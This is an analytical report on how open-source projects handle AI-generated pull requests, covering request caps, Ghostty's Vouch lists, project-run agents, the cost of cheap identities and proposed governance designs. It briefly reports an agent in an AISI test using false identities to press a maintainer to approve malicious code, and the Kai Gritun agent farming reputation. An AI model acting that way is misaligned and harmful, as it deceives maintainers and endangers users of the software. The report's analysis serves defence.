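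A bigger weakness of capping open requests per account is that many unwanted requests come from accounts that send only one. Raskin and colleagues traced the 1,786 flagged pull requests in their study of AI slop to 1,074 accounts. The median account sent one flagged request, although one account sent 52. Click, a Python library for command-line programs, received 291 flagged requests from 256 accounts, so a cap of one open request could have held back at most 35. Across all 76 projects in the study, at least two-thirds of the flagged requests would have got through, because the cap never blocks an account's first request to a project.

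A cap therefore suits a burst like Kyverno's twenty pull requests in fifteen minutes. If 256 strangers open one each, a project can restrict pull requests to collaborators, but that also shuts out first-time contributors.

### The 1,786 flagged pull requests

Raskin and colleagues found 1,959 matches for terms such as "slop" or "ai spam", and one of them removed 173 false matches by hand. Of the remaining 1,786 pull requests, 1,748 (97.9%) were closed without being merged. Maintainers closed about nine in ten of these, and bots or the people who submitted them closed the rest. Maintainers had merged 11, and 27 were still open.

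The study selected requests that maintainers had already called slop, so a high rejection rate was almost inevitable, and the 98% figure doesn't apply to AI-made code in general. The study also compares these requests with a sample of ordinary ones from before AI coding tools, of which projects merged about 85%. That comparison has the same problem, because only the slop requests were chosen for being bad.

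In their stated reasons for rejecting pull requests, maintainers described the change as making no sense in 122 cases, pointless in 92, a duplicate in 76 and an incorrect fix in 64. They cited the project's AI policy in 141. (A request could have several reasons.) They merged 11 requests and took parts of 12 others into new pull requests, together just over 1% of the total. So by the maintainers' own judgment, the projects seem to have lost very little code by refusing this group.

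### What filters cost newcomers

Maintainers cited the author's profile as a reason in 82 cases, and a bot cited it in 12 more. Those 12 came from Transformers, a machine-learning library whose bot checks for new GitHub accounts and for accounts that have copied an unusually large number of repositories within 24 hours. Elsewhere, maintainers made similar judgments themselves, for instance about new accounts that opened several requests in a short time.

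A new account and a large number of copied projects are reasonable warning signs. An agent that sends patches to many projects has to copy each one first, and an operator whose account gets blocked may open another. But a beginner's account is usually new too, and a student who has just discovered open source may well copy a dozen projects in an evening.

The study can't show how often this happens. Raskin and colleagues did not establish which authors were human or how old their accounts were, and they warn that maintainers may have confused AI output with inexperienced people's work. They take some reassurance from the low share of authors who protested, 4.1%, but this is weak evidence because a beginner whose first contribution is labelled "slop" may be the person least likely to argue. Many contributions were closed without a stated reason, so beginners can't tell what to correct and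 researchers can't tell whether the account's age played a part. Afroz and colleagues found a drop in merges for one-time contributors, which could also reflect either worse code or harsher filtering.

A hypothetical project gets 100 pull requests from strangers in a month. Twenty come from beginners who would learn from a review, and the other 80 are unwanted. Fifteen of the beginners' requests and 40 of the unwanted ones come from accounts less than a month old. A filter that closes every request from a new account therefore removes half of the unwanted requests and three-quarters of the beginners' requests. If the operators behind the unwanted requests then create accounts a month in advance, the filter removes only beginners' requests, because someone who decides today to contribute for the first time can't prepare that way.

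GitHub's age exemption restricts new accounts much less than such a filter, because an account too young for the exemption can still submit requests up to the cap. Beginners rarely have more than one or two requests open, so the cap hardly affects them. But most accounts in the study had also sent only one flagged request, so a cap high enough for beginners lets most of those requests through.

Checks on the change itself apply equally to new and old accounts. Raskin and colleagues suggest automating checks for failed builds, missing evidence of testing and breaches of written rules. Some projects already do this. The bot for Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks contributors for a screenshot or video showing that they tested the change. Electron's bot invites people to resubmit if it closed their request by mistake. Going by the reasons maintainers gave, failed builds, missing evidence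 and duplicates account for at most 185 of the flagged requests, about a tenth. The true share could be larger, since many of the requests closed without explanation may have had the same faults.

AutoGPT has gone further with such checks, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*. In May, AutoGPT had around 150 open pull requests, many of them written by agents. Better documentation had made no difference because agents didn't look for it, so the maintainers put short instructions next to the code they apply to. Tests must cover a set share of the code, and contributors must fill in a template that includes a test plan. Contributors must also sign a legal agreement in a web browser, which agents currently do badly. If nobody signs within a week, the project closes the request. The maintainers are more patient with people who ignore the template, since Tindle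 takes this as a sign that they are probably human.

AutoGPT warns agents in its instructions that it will automatically close any request that doesn't follow the template. The maintainers built a tool to do this but never needed to run it, because the agents complied. The threat may be why they complied, or they might have followed the template without it. AutoGPT could find out by removing the threat from some copies of the instructions and keeping it in the others.

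Tindle reports that broken pull requests have almost disappeared. AutoGPT now gets working code that doesn't fit its plans, and a person has to decide whether it belongs in the project.

### Projects that use their own agents

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells tools for building AI software, has its own agents write many of the fixes for its AI SDK, a free library for adding language models to applications. By late June 2026, the library had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes the system the company set up to work through them.

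Suppose a user reports that the library crashes on a certain kind of file. One agent sorts the report, and another tries to reproduce the crash. If it can, a third agent writes a fix and a fourth reviews it. The user has told the maintainers what they didn't know, that the crash happens and what triggers it. A person still has to judge the agent's patch and decide whether to merge it, but nobody has to work out whether a stranger's patch is safe.

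Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says the team learns to trust a "particular agent configuration" that has often fixed a certain type of bug. Human contributors earn trust in a similar way, but for an agent this kind of trust works better when the project controls the configuration. Vercel knows which instructions its agent runs on and can compare the agent's record before and after any change to them. An outsider's agent could have an equally good record under one account name, but its operator might replace the model without telling anyone. A project can also withdraw a task from its own agent immediately, without having to influence the agent's motives or find its operator.

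After four weeks, Vercel claimed that its agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues. By these early figures, other authors still wrote at least 65% of the merged pull requests. An agent can also close an issue without solving the user's problem. It would help to know how many issues users reopened, how many faults the merged changes caused, and how many hours people spent reviewing.

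Astro, a free framework for building websites, uses agents in a similar way. Its creator, Fred Schott, told MacManus that for five years issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them. Agents now reproduce each problem and suggest a fix, and the person who reported it checks whether the fix works before a maintainer looks at it. This is a good use of that person's time because they already have the software and the problem in front of them.

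Flue, Schott's newer project for building agents, no longer accepts outside pull requests. It closes them automatically, turning bug reports and fixes into issues and feature proposals into discussions. tldraw also refuses outside pull requests, and its maintainers prefer to create them with their own agents. Outsiders can still describe what they want, so the project keeps some of the value of their work without reviewing their code.

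A project that replaces outsiders' agents with its own has to pay to run them. Tindle describes an outsider's agent as "somebody else paying for your compute". AutoGPT's own testing system runs eight agents on a pull request, and the maintainers found it too expensive to use on most pull requests. A company can treat this as a business cost, but a library with two volunteers and no income may not be able to afford it.

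Agents that a project invites can also fill its queue. In late October curl joined a free Anthropic programme that scans open-source code for vulnerabilities, and on 5 November it received 45 claims in a single email. Stenberg filed them over several days to avoid overloading his colleagues. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the weakness it warned about. Stenberg valued the findings but wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if they stayed so trivial. Because curl had invited the scanner, he could spread out the claims and can end the arrangement, neither of which he can do with the hundreds of strangers who send their own reports.

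### What a project loses without outside code

Reports take curl more work to handle than patches do. Automated checks filter its pull requests, while security reports took up most of Stenberg's working days, and he complains that very few reporters ever supply a fix. Asking outsiders for reports makes sense if they take less work than patches, but if curl copied Flue, it would turn away the contributions it handles most easily and ask for more of the kind it is struggling with. Stenberg thinks even an imperfect patch helps, because it shows the maintainers what the reporter means and gets them most of the way to a solution.

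A stranger's patch can also contain knowledge that no report conveys. Someone who uses a library on an unusual machine may have spent a week testing a fix there, and the project's agent can't repeat those tests without the machine. Converting the patch into an issue keeps the description and perhaps a link to the code, but a maintainer or an agent then has to work out why the author wrote the code that way. The 23 flagged requests that maintainers merged or borrowed from are weak evidence about this loss, because they come from a group that maintainers had marked as worthless. To measure it, Flue could compare the share of its converted requests that led to a merged fix with the share of outside requests that similar projects merge.

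Over decades, outsiders' patches can make up much of a project. Stenberg counted 1,465 people whose changes curl had merged by May 2026, and 573 of them had written code that was still in use. The count includes both regular developers and people who sent one fix and left, but few projects could hire that many programmers.

The loss of future maintainers, who usually start by sending small patches, would take longer to notice. Someone who reports a bug to Flue and then checks an agent's fix learns how the software fails but gets no practice changing it or defending a design to a reviewer. The person who approves the agent's work needs that experience. Vercel can hire people who gained it elsewhere, but a volunteer project usually can't, and there would be fewer such people to hire if many projects closed to outside code.

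SQLite, a widely used database program, accepts bug reports but not outside code, so a project can operate under this restriction. That doesn't help a project that depends on recruiting volunteers from its contributors. AutoGPT suggests a small remedy for projects that rebuild an outsider's fix themselves, which is to name the outsider as a co-author. This rewards the outsider for contributing but doesn't teach them how to review code.

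Schott told MacManus that once Flue has turned a pull request into an issue or discussion, the team tries to work out "the right way to bring people on". The team could invite people who write good reports to become collaborators and let them submit code while the project stays closed to everyone else. A maintainer would first have to decide which of those strangers to trust.

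## Ghostty: vouching for contributors and publicly listing banned ones

Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, maintains Ghostty in his free time. Ghostty is a terminal emulator, a program that gives programmers a window for typing commands. Like Flue's team, he had to decide which strangers to trust. In February 2026 he released Vouch, a tool that lets maintainers list the people who may submit code and publicly name those they have banned.

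Hashimoto does not object to AI itself. Ghostty contains plenty of AI-assisted code, and he gives new issues to an agent most mornings, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. The agent's hit rate is only 10 to 20 percent, but he finds it useful for sorting issues. He told SpecStory that before AI he received perhaps one bad pull request every six months, and that it now felt like one every other week.

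Ghostty first required contributors to disclose AI use, then moved to immediately banning anyone who contributed bad AI-generated work, and later adopted vouching. A newsletter post, *the driver not the car*, quotes an early version of the ban policy, under which such people would be "banned and ridiculed in public". The project now lists banned contributors publicly instead of ridiculing them.

### How a stranger gets permission

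Under Ghostty's contribution guide, a newcomer opens a discussion that describes what they want to change and why. They must keep it short and write it themselves, without AI. If a maintainer replies "!vouch", the newcomer can submit pull requests. Until then, software closes any they open, though they can still report bugs, suggest features and ask questions. A maintainer might need two minutes to read the newcomer's description, compared with half an hour for a pull request. People who had contributed before the system began also had to apply.

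By default, anyone with write access to the repository can vouch for a newcomer. Hashimoto, who posts as mitchellh, later added options to let other people vouch and to let an organisation keep one list for all its repositories. A newly vouched contributor can't vouch for anyone else unless the project gives them that right.

Vouch lets each project decide how to use the lists. A project can drop the vouching requirement and block only the people it has denounced, which is Vouch's term for adding someone to the ban list. Newcomers then face no extra step, but a banned person can return under a new name.

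Bots pass Vouch's check automatically, which makes sense for bots that a project installs to keep its software up to date. An autonomous agent with an ordinary user account needs a vouch like anyone else. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* does not separately ban such agents, but it requires a human to fully understand the code and to review and edit any AI-written text in discussions. An agent working alone could hardly meet those requirements. However, Vouch checks only whether the account is on the list, so an operator could write an honest request, get the vouch and then hand the account to an agent.

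When another project that uses Vouch closes a pull request, it tells the contributor that the closure isn't permanent. It suggests writing good bug reports or helping others reproduce bugs, which gives maintainers some work to judge before they vouch for the person. A limited, earned role like this could replace a ban, and it is open to anyone.

### How someone gets onto the ban list

Ghostty's contribution guide and AI policy set different thresholds for a ban. Under the guide, only people who repeatedly break the rules or submit poor work are banned. The policy applies the ban to people who produce bad contributions that are clearly AI-generated, and doesn't mention repetition. A single careless AI-written patch could therefore lead to a ban under the policy but not under the guide.

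A maintainer can denounce someone with a single comment and may add a reason, such as Vouch's example, "Submitted AI slop". Bots then close everything the person posts to the project. Maintainers are exempt from the AI policy because they have already shown good judgment.

Neither document describes an appeal, an expiry date or a way to earn permission back. The software would allow all of these, since maintainers can remove a name as easily as they add one. But the bots would close any request a banned person made on Ghostty's own pages, so that person would have to reach a maintainer some other way. Ghostty offers help to junior developers who want to learn and are willing to do without AI, but it doesn't extend that offer to people it has already banned.

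Other projects can configure Vouch to read Ghostty's lists of trusted and banned people. In his announcement, mitchellh hoped that a decision in one project would eventually have "ripple effects" in others. Each project chooses whose lists to use, but if several rely on Ghostty's, a beginner whose clumsy patch looked AI-generated could lose access to projects whose maintainers never saw the patch.

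Sharing ban lists would probably achieve little, judging by the 1,786 flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected. If all 76 projects had shared one list and added each of the 1,074 accounts immediately after its first flagged request, the list could have blocked the other 712 requests, or 40%. Separate lists, like GitHub's cap on open requests, could have blocked at most a third. Sharing also doesn't stop people from opening new accounts. Requiring a vouch is much more powerful because it stops even an account's first pull request.

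### Adoption so far

Many programmers noticed Vouch. The software directory Ecosyste.ms recorded 3,024 stars and 45 copies of the repository eleven days after Hashimoto created it. A star is only a bookmark, so the star count is weak evidence of use. Users of Plone, a system for managing websites, discussed the tool in a forum thread called *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*.

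Other projects borrowed from Ghostty's rules. The *AI Policy* of the search engine SearXNG repeats "Bad AI drivers will be denounced". GregTech, a Minecraft add-on, softened this in its *AI Policy* to "may be blocked", which lets maintainers give a warning first.

No published figures seem to show how vouching affected Ghostty's pull request queue, and Hashimoto describes the system as experimental. He could count the pull requests the bot closed, how many of their authors then asked for a vouch, and how many of those requests he approved. If most authors never asked, he would still need to find out whether they were careless operators or people with one good fix who didn't want to go through the process.

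Any comparison over a longer period will have to account for Ghostty's move from GitHub to another site. Hashimoto (2026) announced the move in April in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*. Borisov, in *Ghostty Developer Loses Confidence in GitHub’s Reliability*, reports that the project will move gradually and keep a read-only copy on GitHub. Vouch can work on other sites, but its lists consist of usernames, so somebody will have to check that a familiar name on the new site belongs to the same person.

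### Why cheap identities make bans weak

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem as a large community whose members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see what a name has done before, but not who is behind it.

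When names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. Cheating gains a point in one round and loses at least as much in the next, so members have no reason to cheat. When members can freely change names, a cheat can take the 2 points, return under a new name and meet a trusting partner again. Members could all threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence. That would deter a rational cheat, but one mistake or one malicious member would end cooperation for everyone.

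In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with established members sometimes cheating them, until they are established themselves. Anyone who changes names has to start again as a newcomer. If a tenth of the members leave each round, a member stays for ten rounds on average and would earn 10 points if everyone always cooperated. The dues reduce this to about 9.5. Friedman and Resnick proved that when members can change names freely, the community is large and mistakes occasionally happen, no stable arrangement does substantially better. Honest newcomers have to put up with being cheated because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have changed names.

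For an operator deciding whether to break a project's rules, the argument comes down to a simple condition. Let *p* be the chance of a ban, *S* the value of the account's old standing, *R* the cost of rebuilding it under a new name, and *G* the gain from the breach. A rational operator is deterred when

*p* × min(*S*, *R*) > *G*

The smaller of *S* and *R* counts because a banned operator can either give up the standing or rebuild it, and will choose the smaller loss. The condition is about the operator because an agent may have no lasting preferences through which a ban could deter it.

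Suppose an operator saves two hours by submitting an agent's work without reading it, and the chance of a ban is 50%. All the figures in the table are invented and measured in hours of the operator's time.

| Account | Value of standing | Cost of rebuilding | Average loss from the breach | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free new account, in a project that treats all accounts alike | 50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | No |
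| Three months of work at three hours a week | 50 | 36 | 18 | Yes |
| The same account, when the operator plans to leave soon | 3 | 36 | 1.5 | No |

With the free account, the operator would lose only six minutes even if they were certain to be caught. The three-month account deters this breach well, as long as the operator still wants to use it.

But every honest newcomer also has to put in those 36 hours. If twenty people join, they spend 720 hours together, perhaps to deter one careless operator. The project could ask for much less. With a 50% chance of a ban, anything above four hours outweighs a two-hour gain, and with an 80% chance, anything above two and a half hours does. So if maintainers get better at catching breaches, they can require less work from newcomers.

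Ghostty requires very little effort from newcomers. If a vouch request takes 15 minutes to write and maintainers approve most of them, having to write another one won't deter many operators. The request is more useful for containment, because a maintainer reads it before any code arrives. Even so, someone who wants to fix one typo may decide that asking isn't worth the effort, and the project will never hear from them.

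In their model, Friedman and Resnick also found that newcomers earn trust more efficiently through dues that benefit established members than through an initial period of low-stakes activity that benefits nobody. Reproducing a reported bug would therefore be better than waiting 30 days for an account to mature, but only if checking the newcomer's result takes less time than the result saves. Curl's experience with vulnerability reports shows that checking may take longer.

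Shared lists of trusted people change both sides of the condition. They make standing more valuable, because one vouch gives access to several projects, but they also let a banned operator regain standing through whichever of those projects is easiest to join. If one maintainer vouches for anyone who asks politely, a polite request is enough to regain standing at every project that accepts that maintainer's list.

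### Fees and permanent names

A project could charge money instead of requiring time, as with the reporting fee that Stenberg rejected for curl. Friedman and Resnick also had doubts about fees, because a fee high enough to deter rich members excludes poor ones. The best compromise will often exclude some poor members and still fail to deter the richest. A company that runs agents could easily pay a fee that a student couldn't afford.

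They preferred a name that each person can get only once in a given community. A trusted intermediary checks who the person is, then certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other members know that the person has only one name there, but not who the person is. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, proposed enforcing this limit in person, at "pseudonym parties" where each attendee receives one online identity.

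Such a name would make a ban much harder for operators of agents to escape, because all of an operator's agents would share one standing. GitHub limits free machine accounts with a similar aim, but its limit is harder to enforce. A permanent name would also make a wrongful ban far more serious, because the victim couldn't start again. A project that required permanent names would need an appeal process, which Ghostty's rules lack.

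When contributors can easily change names, public ban lists punish the wrong people most. A student who contributes under their real name and shows the account to employers may lose a reputation built over years because of one bad patch, while someone who runs agents from throwaway accounts loses only the six minutes it takes to open a new one.

### When an agent earns the standing

The risk of losing the three-month account deterred its operator because building another would take 36 hours of work. If an agent does that work and the operator spends only an hour setting it up, the average loss from a ban falls from 18 hours to half an hour, which is less than the two-hour gain. Each account still takes three months to build, but an operator can start a dozen on the same day and keep eleven in reserve. Running the model also costs money, though probably much less than 36 hours of a programmer's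 time.

People were faking reputations before agents could do it for them. Gooding (2024), in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, covered a warning about this practice, called reputation farming, from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. Its members had noticed users adding activity to already closed issues and pull requests to make their profiles look more impressive. A maintainer who looked closely could see that this activity contributed nothing.

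An agent called Kai Gritun was harder to dismiss in early 2026, because its code was useful. It submitted pull requests to several well-known projects, and its work passed human review. The developer Nolan Lawson learned of it when it emailed him. Socket, a security company, investigated and found that Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw. Socket concluded that the agent was generating activity to look trustworthy.

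Socket found nothing malicious in the code, and the motive is inferred from the advertising. Many human consultants contribute to open source partly to attract clients, and people generally accept this if the work is good. The case is worrying mainly because an agent can produce the evidence maintainers use to decide whom to trust. A record of accepted patches used to suggest that someone had spent weeks learning how several projects worked, but it may now mean only that someone left an agent running.

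Rules that count past contributions are the most exposed to operators who hide their agents. GitHub exempts people with an earlier merged pull request from its cap, and Godot lifts its limits on newcomers after their fourth merge. A hidden agent could pass both tests with a few small fixes. Vouch is somewhat better protected because a person makes each decision and can ask questions first.

Automatic scoring would weaken that protection. In *Show HN*, rosslazer presented an index that collects public Vouch lists from GitHub and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The planned next step was to let Vouch use these scores to approve contributors automatically. An agent that had persuaded one maintainer of a popular project to vouch for it could then be approved at other projects without anyone there reading a request.

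A contributor can also earn standing through useful work and then abuse it, as happened with xz, a compression tool installed on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz for more than two years, while other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, urged its overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan gained the authority to publish releases and used it to hide code that could have given attackers access to a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking slightly too long.

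The threat of losing an account could not have deterred Jia Tan, who had presumably built up the standing in order to exploit it. Under the condition above, if a breach is worth 1,000 hours to an attacker, an average loss of 18 hours will not deter them. Such an attack used to take people years of patient work, but an agent could do much of that work for several projects at once.

The pressure tactics can be automated too. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent in one of its tests used false identities to press a real maintainer to approve malicious code, and that the maintainer refused.

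That maintainer was still checking the code itself, so a convincing identity wasn't enough. A vouch from Ghostty likewise only lets a contributor submit pull requests, which a maintainer reviews before merging. An agent that builds up a record just to get vouched for can waste reviewers' time, but it can't publish a release. Jia Tan was able to publish releases because the xz project relied on a good record instead of having a second person check the work.

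## Three proposed designs: a ladder of sanctions, review credits and a governance file

Ghostty's maintainers can vouch for a contributor or ban one, but their written rules contain nothing in between. Three papers from 2026 propose fuller arrangements for agents: graduated sanctions for a knowledge base that agents maintain, credits that operators earn by reviewing and spend by submitting, and a file in which a software project sets out its rules on risk and evidence. None reports results from a live project.

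### Roles and reputation in a knowledge base run by agents

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base in which agents write, review and challenge short entries. People had to check the agents' work at Matplotlib and Wikipedia, but in this design agents do the reviewing, so reviewing capacity can grow with the number of submissions. Human administrators handle disputes that the agents can't settle.

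An agent can submit entries as a contributor, vote on them as a reviewer, or challenge entries that others have accepted as a disputer, and it can hold several of these roles at once. A separate program that never votes makes every change to an entry's status, so no agent can publish its own work directly.

Agents gain roles through a reputation score:

*r* = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Here *α* counts good outcomes, such as an accepted entry or a vote that matched the final decision, and *β* counts bad ones, such as a rejected entry or a sanction. Both start at 1, which gives a newcomer a score of 0.5. After 18 accepted entries and two rejected ones, an agent's score is 19 / 22, or about 0.86.

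Both counts shrink at the same rate while an agent is inactive, so the score stays the same but later outcomes affect it more. At the rate Johnson used in a simulation, 100 idle rounds reduce counts of 19 and 3 to about 7 and 1.1. A single rejection then lowers the score to 0.77, compared with 0.83 without the break.

The weight of an agent's vote also depends on how far other agents trust it:

*w* = *γr* + (1 − *γ*)*t*

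The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the agent's own record and its trust value *t*. EigenTrust, the method that calculates *t*, gives more weight to the opinions of trusted agents, starting with a few that administrators endorse. A hundred new accounts that approve of one another therefore gain little trust. But new accounts cost almost nothing, and Johnson concedes that someone who creates enough of them could still outweigh the trusted agents.

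Newcomers' entries go into a separate queue for closer checking, and newcomers can't review. An agent with enough past activity and a high enough score may review, and a still higher score lets it challenge accepted entries. Wikipedia's bot trials also lead from limited to wider permissions, but a person decides whether to grant them, while in this design the software grants them automatically based on the score.

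Most entries never reach a vote. If no agent objects within a set time, for instance three hours on a low-sensitivity topic, the software accepts the entry. An objection leads to a vote, and an unclear vote goes to an arbiter.

### From a warning to a ban

The ladder of sanctions starts with a warning. Further violations lead to a limit on how much the agent can submit, then suspension of some privileges, and eventually a ban. Johnson gives no thresholds or durations for these steps. Serious violations count for more, so an agent that helps rig votes moves up faster than one that submits bad entries.

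A stateless agent forgets a warning when its session ends. Johnson therefore proposes that the knowledge base publish its rules and each agent's status in machine-readable form, for example at a web address that answers queries. An agent could send its identifier at the start of a session and learn that it may submit only two entries a day until Friday. Its operator could make the same query, or program the agent not to start work during a suspension. The limit applies even if neither checks, and Johnson doesn't accept ignorance of it as a defence.

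Johnson also separates deterrence from containment in this way. An attentive operator, or an agent with a memory, can see that another violation would lead to a loss of access and may avoid one. If the agent forgets and nobody is watching it, a rate limit still reduces the damage, for example from a possible 500 bad entries a day to at most two.

Johnson would identify faulty agents by the pattern of their errors, since random mistakes suggest a malfunction and mistakes that consistently favour one outcome suggest manipulation. Faulty agents go into quarantine, where their votes count for less and their entries wait in a low-priority queue, but their violations don't move them up the ladder of sanctions. An operator can also start the quarantine by reporting the fault. This gives operators a good reason to disclose a malfunction, which most of the policies on AI-generated code don't do.

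Quarantine has a time limit so that reviewers don't keep spending effort on an agent that nobody repairs. When the limit passes, the agent moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions. The limit also helps against an operator who disguises manipulation as random error, because the operator's agent can't stay in quarantine forever.

### How an agent with false citations moves up and down

An agent with the 0.86 score from the earlier example could start citing papers that don't exist if its search tool broke. The first such entry might be well written and follow the procedural rules. If no reviewer looked for the cited paper within three hours, the software would accept the entry, and other agents could then cite it. Johnson allows even shorter waits for trusted contributors, so the agent's good record may make the error harder to catch.

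Johnson acknowledges that rules about conduct can't detect invented content, because the agent that submits it has followed the correct procedure. The ladder helps only after somebody has checked a source. Reviewers that run on the same model may share its mistakes, so a second agent might find an invented paper just as plausible.

The thresholds in this table are invented. Each false citation that reviewers find adds 1 to *β*, and so does each sanction. The agent has no other entries accepted in the meantime.

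| Step | False citations found | Score afterwards | Effect if the agent remembers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3 | 0.73 | None, unless the agent or its operator checks its status |
| Rate limit | 6 | 0.63 | Fewer false citations a day |
| Suspension from submitting | 9 | 0.56 | No new entries until it ends |
| Ban | 12 | 0.50 | No further access under that identity |

If reviewers find only one in three false citations, the agent adds 36 of them before the ban. Johnson gives content violations a low weight, so this slow escalation is consistent with the design. A medical knowledge base would probably need lower thresholds.

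At the higher steps, the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, repair the search tool and resume. In the simulation, each violation counted towards escalation for 50 rounds, so a repaired agent would presumably move back down the ladder as its old violations expired. It could also resubmit a rejected entry with a real source after a waiting period. This is the closest the protocol comes to a restorative role, and Johnson doesn't describe a task that would shorten a suspension.

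The score recovers much more slowly. An agent suspended at a score of 0.56 needs 76 accepted entries in a row to get back to 0.86. A banned agent cannot return, but its score of 0.50 is the same as a new account's, so its operator can open a new account and lose only the permissions that came with the old record.

An agent with a short record could be shut out without being banned. If reviewers reject its first three entries for false citations, its score falls to 1 / 5, or 0.20, and the warning lowers it to 1 / 6, or 0.17. Johnson requires a minimum score for submitting. If the minimum is 0.3, the agent can't submit and presumably can't review either, and its score doesn't recover with time. Letting low scores drift back towards 0.5 would fix this.

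### What the simulation tested

Johnson simulated 100 simple programs, each with one of seven fixed patterns of behaviour, such as voting honestly, approving everything or copying the voter with the highest reputation. Forty of the programs were honest in the moderate setting and 25 in the hostile setting. Johnson ran each configuration 30 times, with 1,000 entries per run, half of them good. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good.

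| Rule | Moderate setting | Hostile setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full protocol without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Full protocol without sanctions | 82.6% | 80.7% |

Hiding votes until everyone has voted helped more than any other feature, because it stopped programs from copying each other. Removing the sanctions changed nothing because no program ever broke enough rules to receive one, so the ladder is untested. Johnson suggests that the reputation scores may have limited bad voters before any sanction applied, or that the thresholds were too lenient.

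The paper also reports that 3.3% of honest or faulty programs received serious sanctions in the moderate setting, but it gives the same figure for the version without sanctions, where the rate should be zero. The simulation therefore provides no usable estimate of how often programs are wrongly penalized.

In another test, Johnson replayed ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the system in which users of X add context to posts. The protocol matched 98.9% of the real decisions, compared with 99.1% for a simple majority. The raters were people, and the test covered only voting. AIngram, a partial version of the protocol, is available as open-source software, but Johnson gives no results from its use.

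### Paying for submissions with reviews

Johnson's ladder applies after an agent has done something wrong. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, would instead require operators to contribute before they submit. His example is a scientific journal for research agents. Under his "evaluate-to-publish" scheme, operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and each submission uses credits in proportion to the reviewing it needs.

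Törnberg doesn't specify how many credits a review earns or a submission requires, so the numbers in this example are invented. Each paper needs three reviews, a review earns one credit, and a submission requires three credits. An operator who wants to submit 40 papers has to supply 120 reviews first. The journal therefore always has enough reviews, however many papers it receives. The scheme doesn't necessarily reduce the number of papers, because an agent may write reviews as easily as it writes papers.

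An agent can also write worthless reviews, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews. Somebody then has to check those checks. If each check takes a third as long as the work it covers, the total for one paper is 3 + 1 + 1/3 and so on, or 4.5 credits. Checking every level is therefore feasible in principle, but it raises the credits needed for a submission by half, and all the checkers could miss the same problems.

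Checking only a sample of reviews takes less work. If the journal checks one review in ten and always recognises a worthless one, an operator who submits worthless reviews keeps nine credits for every review the journal catches. The penalty for each caught review must therefore exceed nine credits for the operator to lose credits on average. But an operator with only two credits can abandon the account to avoid the penalty. Törnberg makes persistent operators accountable rather than individual agents, but the journal still needs a way to recognise an operator who registers twice.

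Operators could also agree to praise each other's papers. If an operator has one such partner among 20 operators and reviewers are assigned at random, the partner gets a particular review one time in 19. But if one person secretly runs ten of the 20, that person also controls nine of the 19 possible reviewers for each of their papers. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and have them record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. He also wants reasons to be recorded and appeals to be heard independently.

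A journal could check its reviewers without adding another layer of review by sending them papers with known errors. Törnberg proposes such papers for experiments that compare different rules, and they would work equally well as spot checks. A reviewer that misses an obvious planted error would lose the review credit. Somebody would have to prepare new papers regularly, because agents could learn to recognise the old ones.

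The scheme fits volunteer software projects less well. If a project receives 50 pull requests a week, each with three agent-written reviews, a maintainer who spends two minutes on each review will spend five hours a week reading them before anyone opens the code. The reviews save time only if maintainers trust them enough to skip some of their own checking. Credits for reproducing bugs might be more useful, since a maintainer can often run the steps and see the failure.

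Newcomers are another difficulty, because a beginner may be able to fix a small bug but not to review other people's code. The project could give every new account enough credits for one submission, but an operator with 40 new accounts would then get 40 free submissions.

Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for research agents that uses reciprocal reviewing. Its rules are machine-readable, and a public log records decisions. He presents it as an illustration and reports no results. He proposes a good test, in which matched groups of agents get the same research tasks, with reviews required in one group and voluntary in the other.

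### A governance file for each project

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the maintainer's perspective and proposes an Agent Governance Manifest, which a project keeps in its repository in two forms, a document for people and a structured file for software. An AGENTS.md file mostly explains how to build and test the code. The manifest adds rules on what evidence a change needs, who must take responsibility for it, and what must happen before a maintainer considers merging it.

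The project first divides its files into risk zones. In the prototype, documentation is low risk, tests and minor configuration are medium, and the main program logic is high. Login code, dependencies and the scripts that run automated checks are critical. The contributor's agent identifies which zones a change touches and drafts an evidence package, which can include test results, a linked issue, known limitations and a list of missing evidence. For riskier changes, a person must also confirm that they have inspected the package and accept responsibility. They don't have to share their prompts or the agent's reasoning.

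| Part of the manifest | What software can check | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk zones | Which zones the changed files belong to | Whether the maintainers drew the zones sensibly |
| Evidence package | Missing or placeholder text, and tests it can run again | Whether the explanations and stated limitations are true |
| Contributor's confirmation | Whether someone filled it in | Whether a person read the change |
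| Review gates | Whether the required items are present | Whether the change should be merged |

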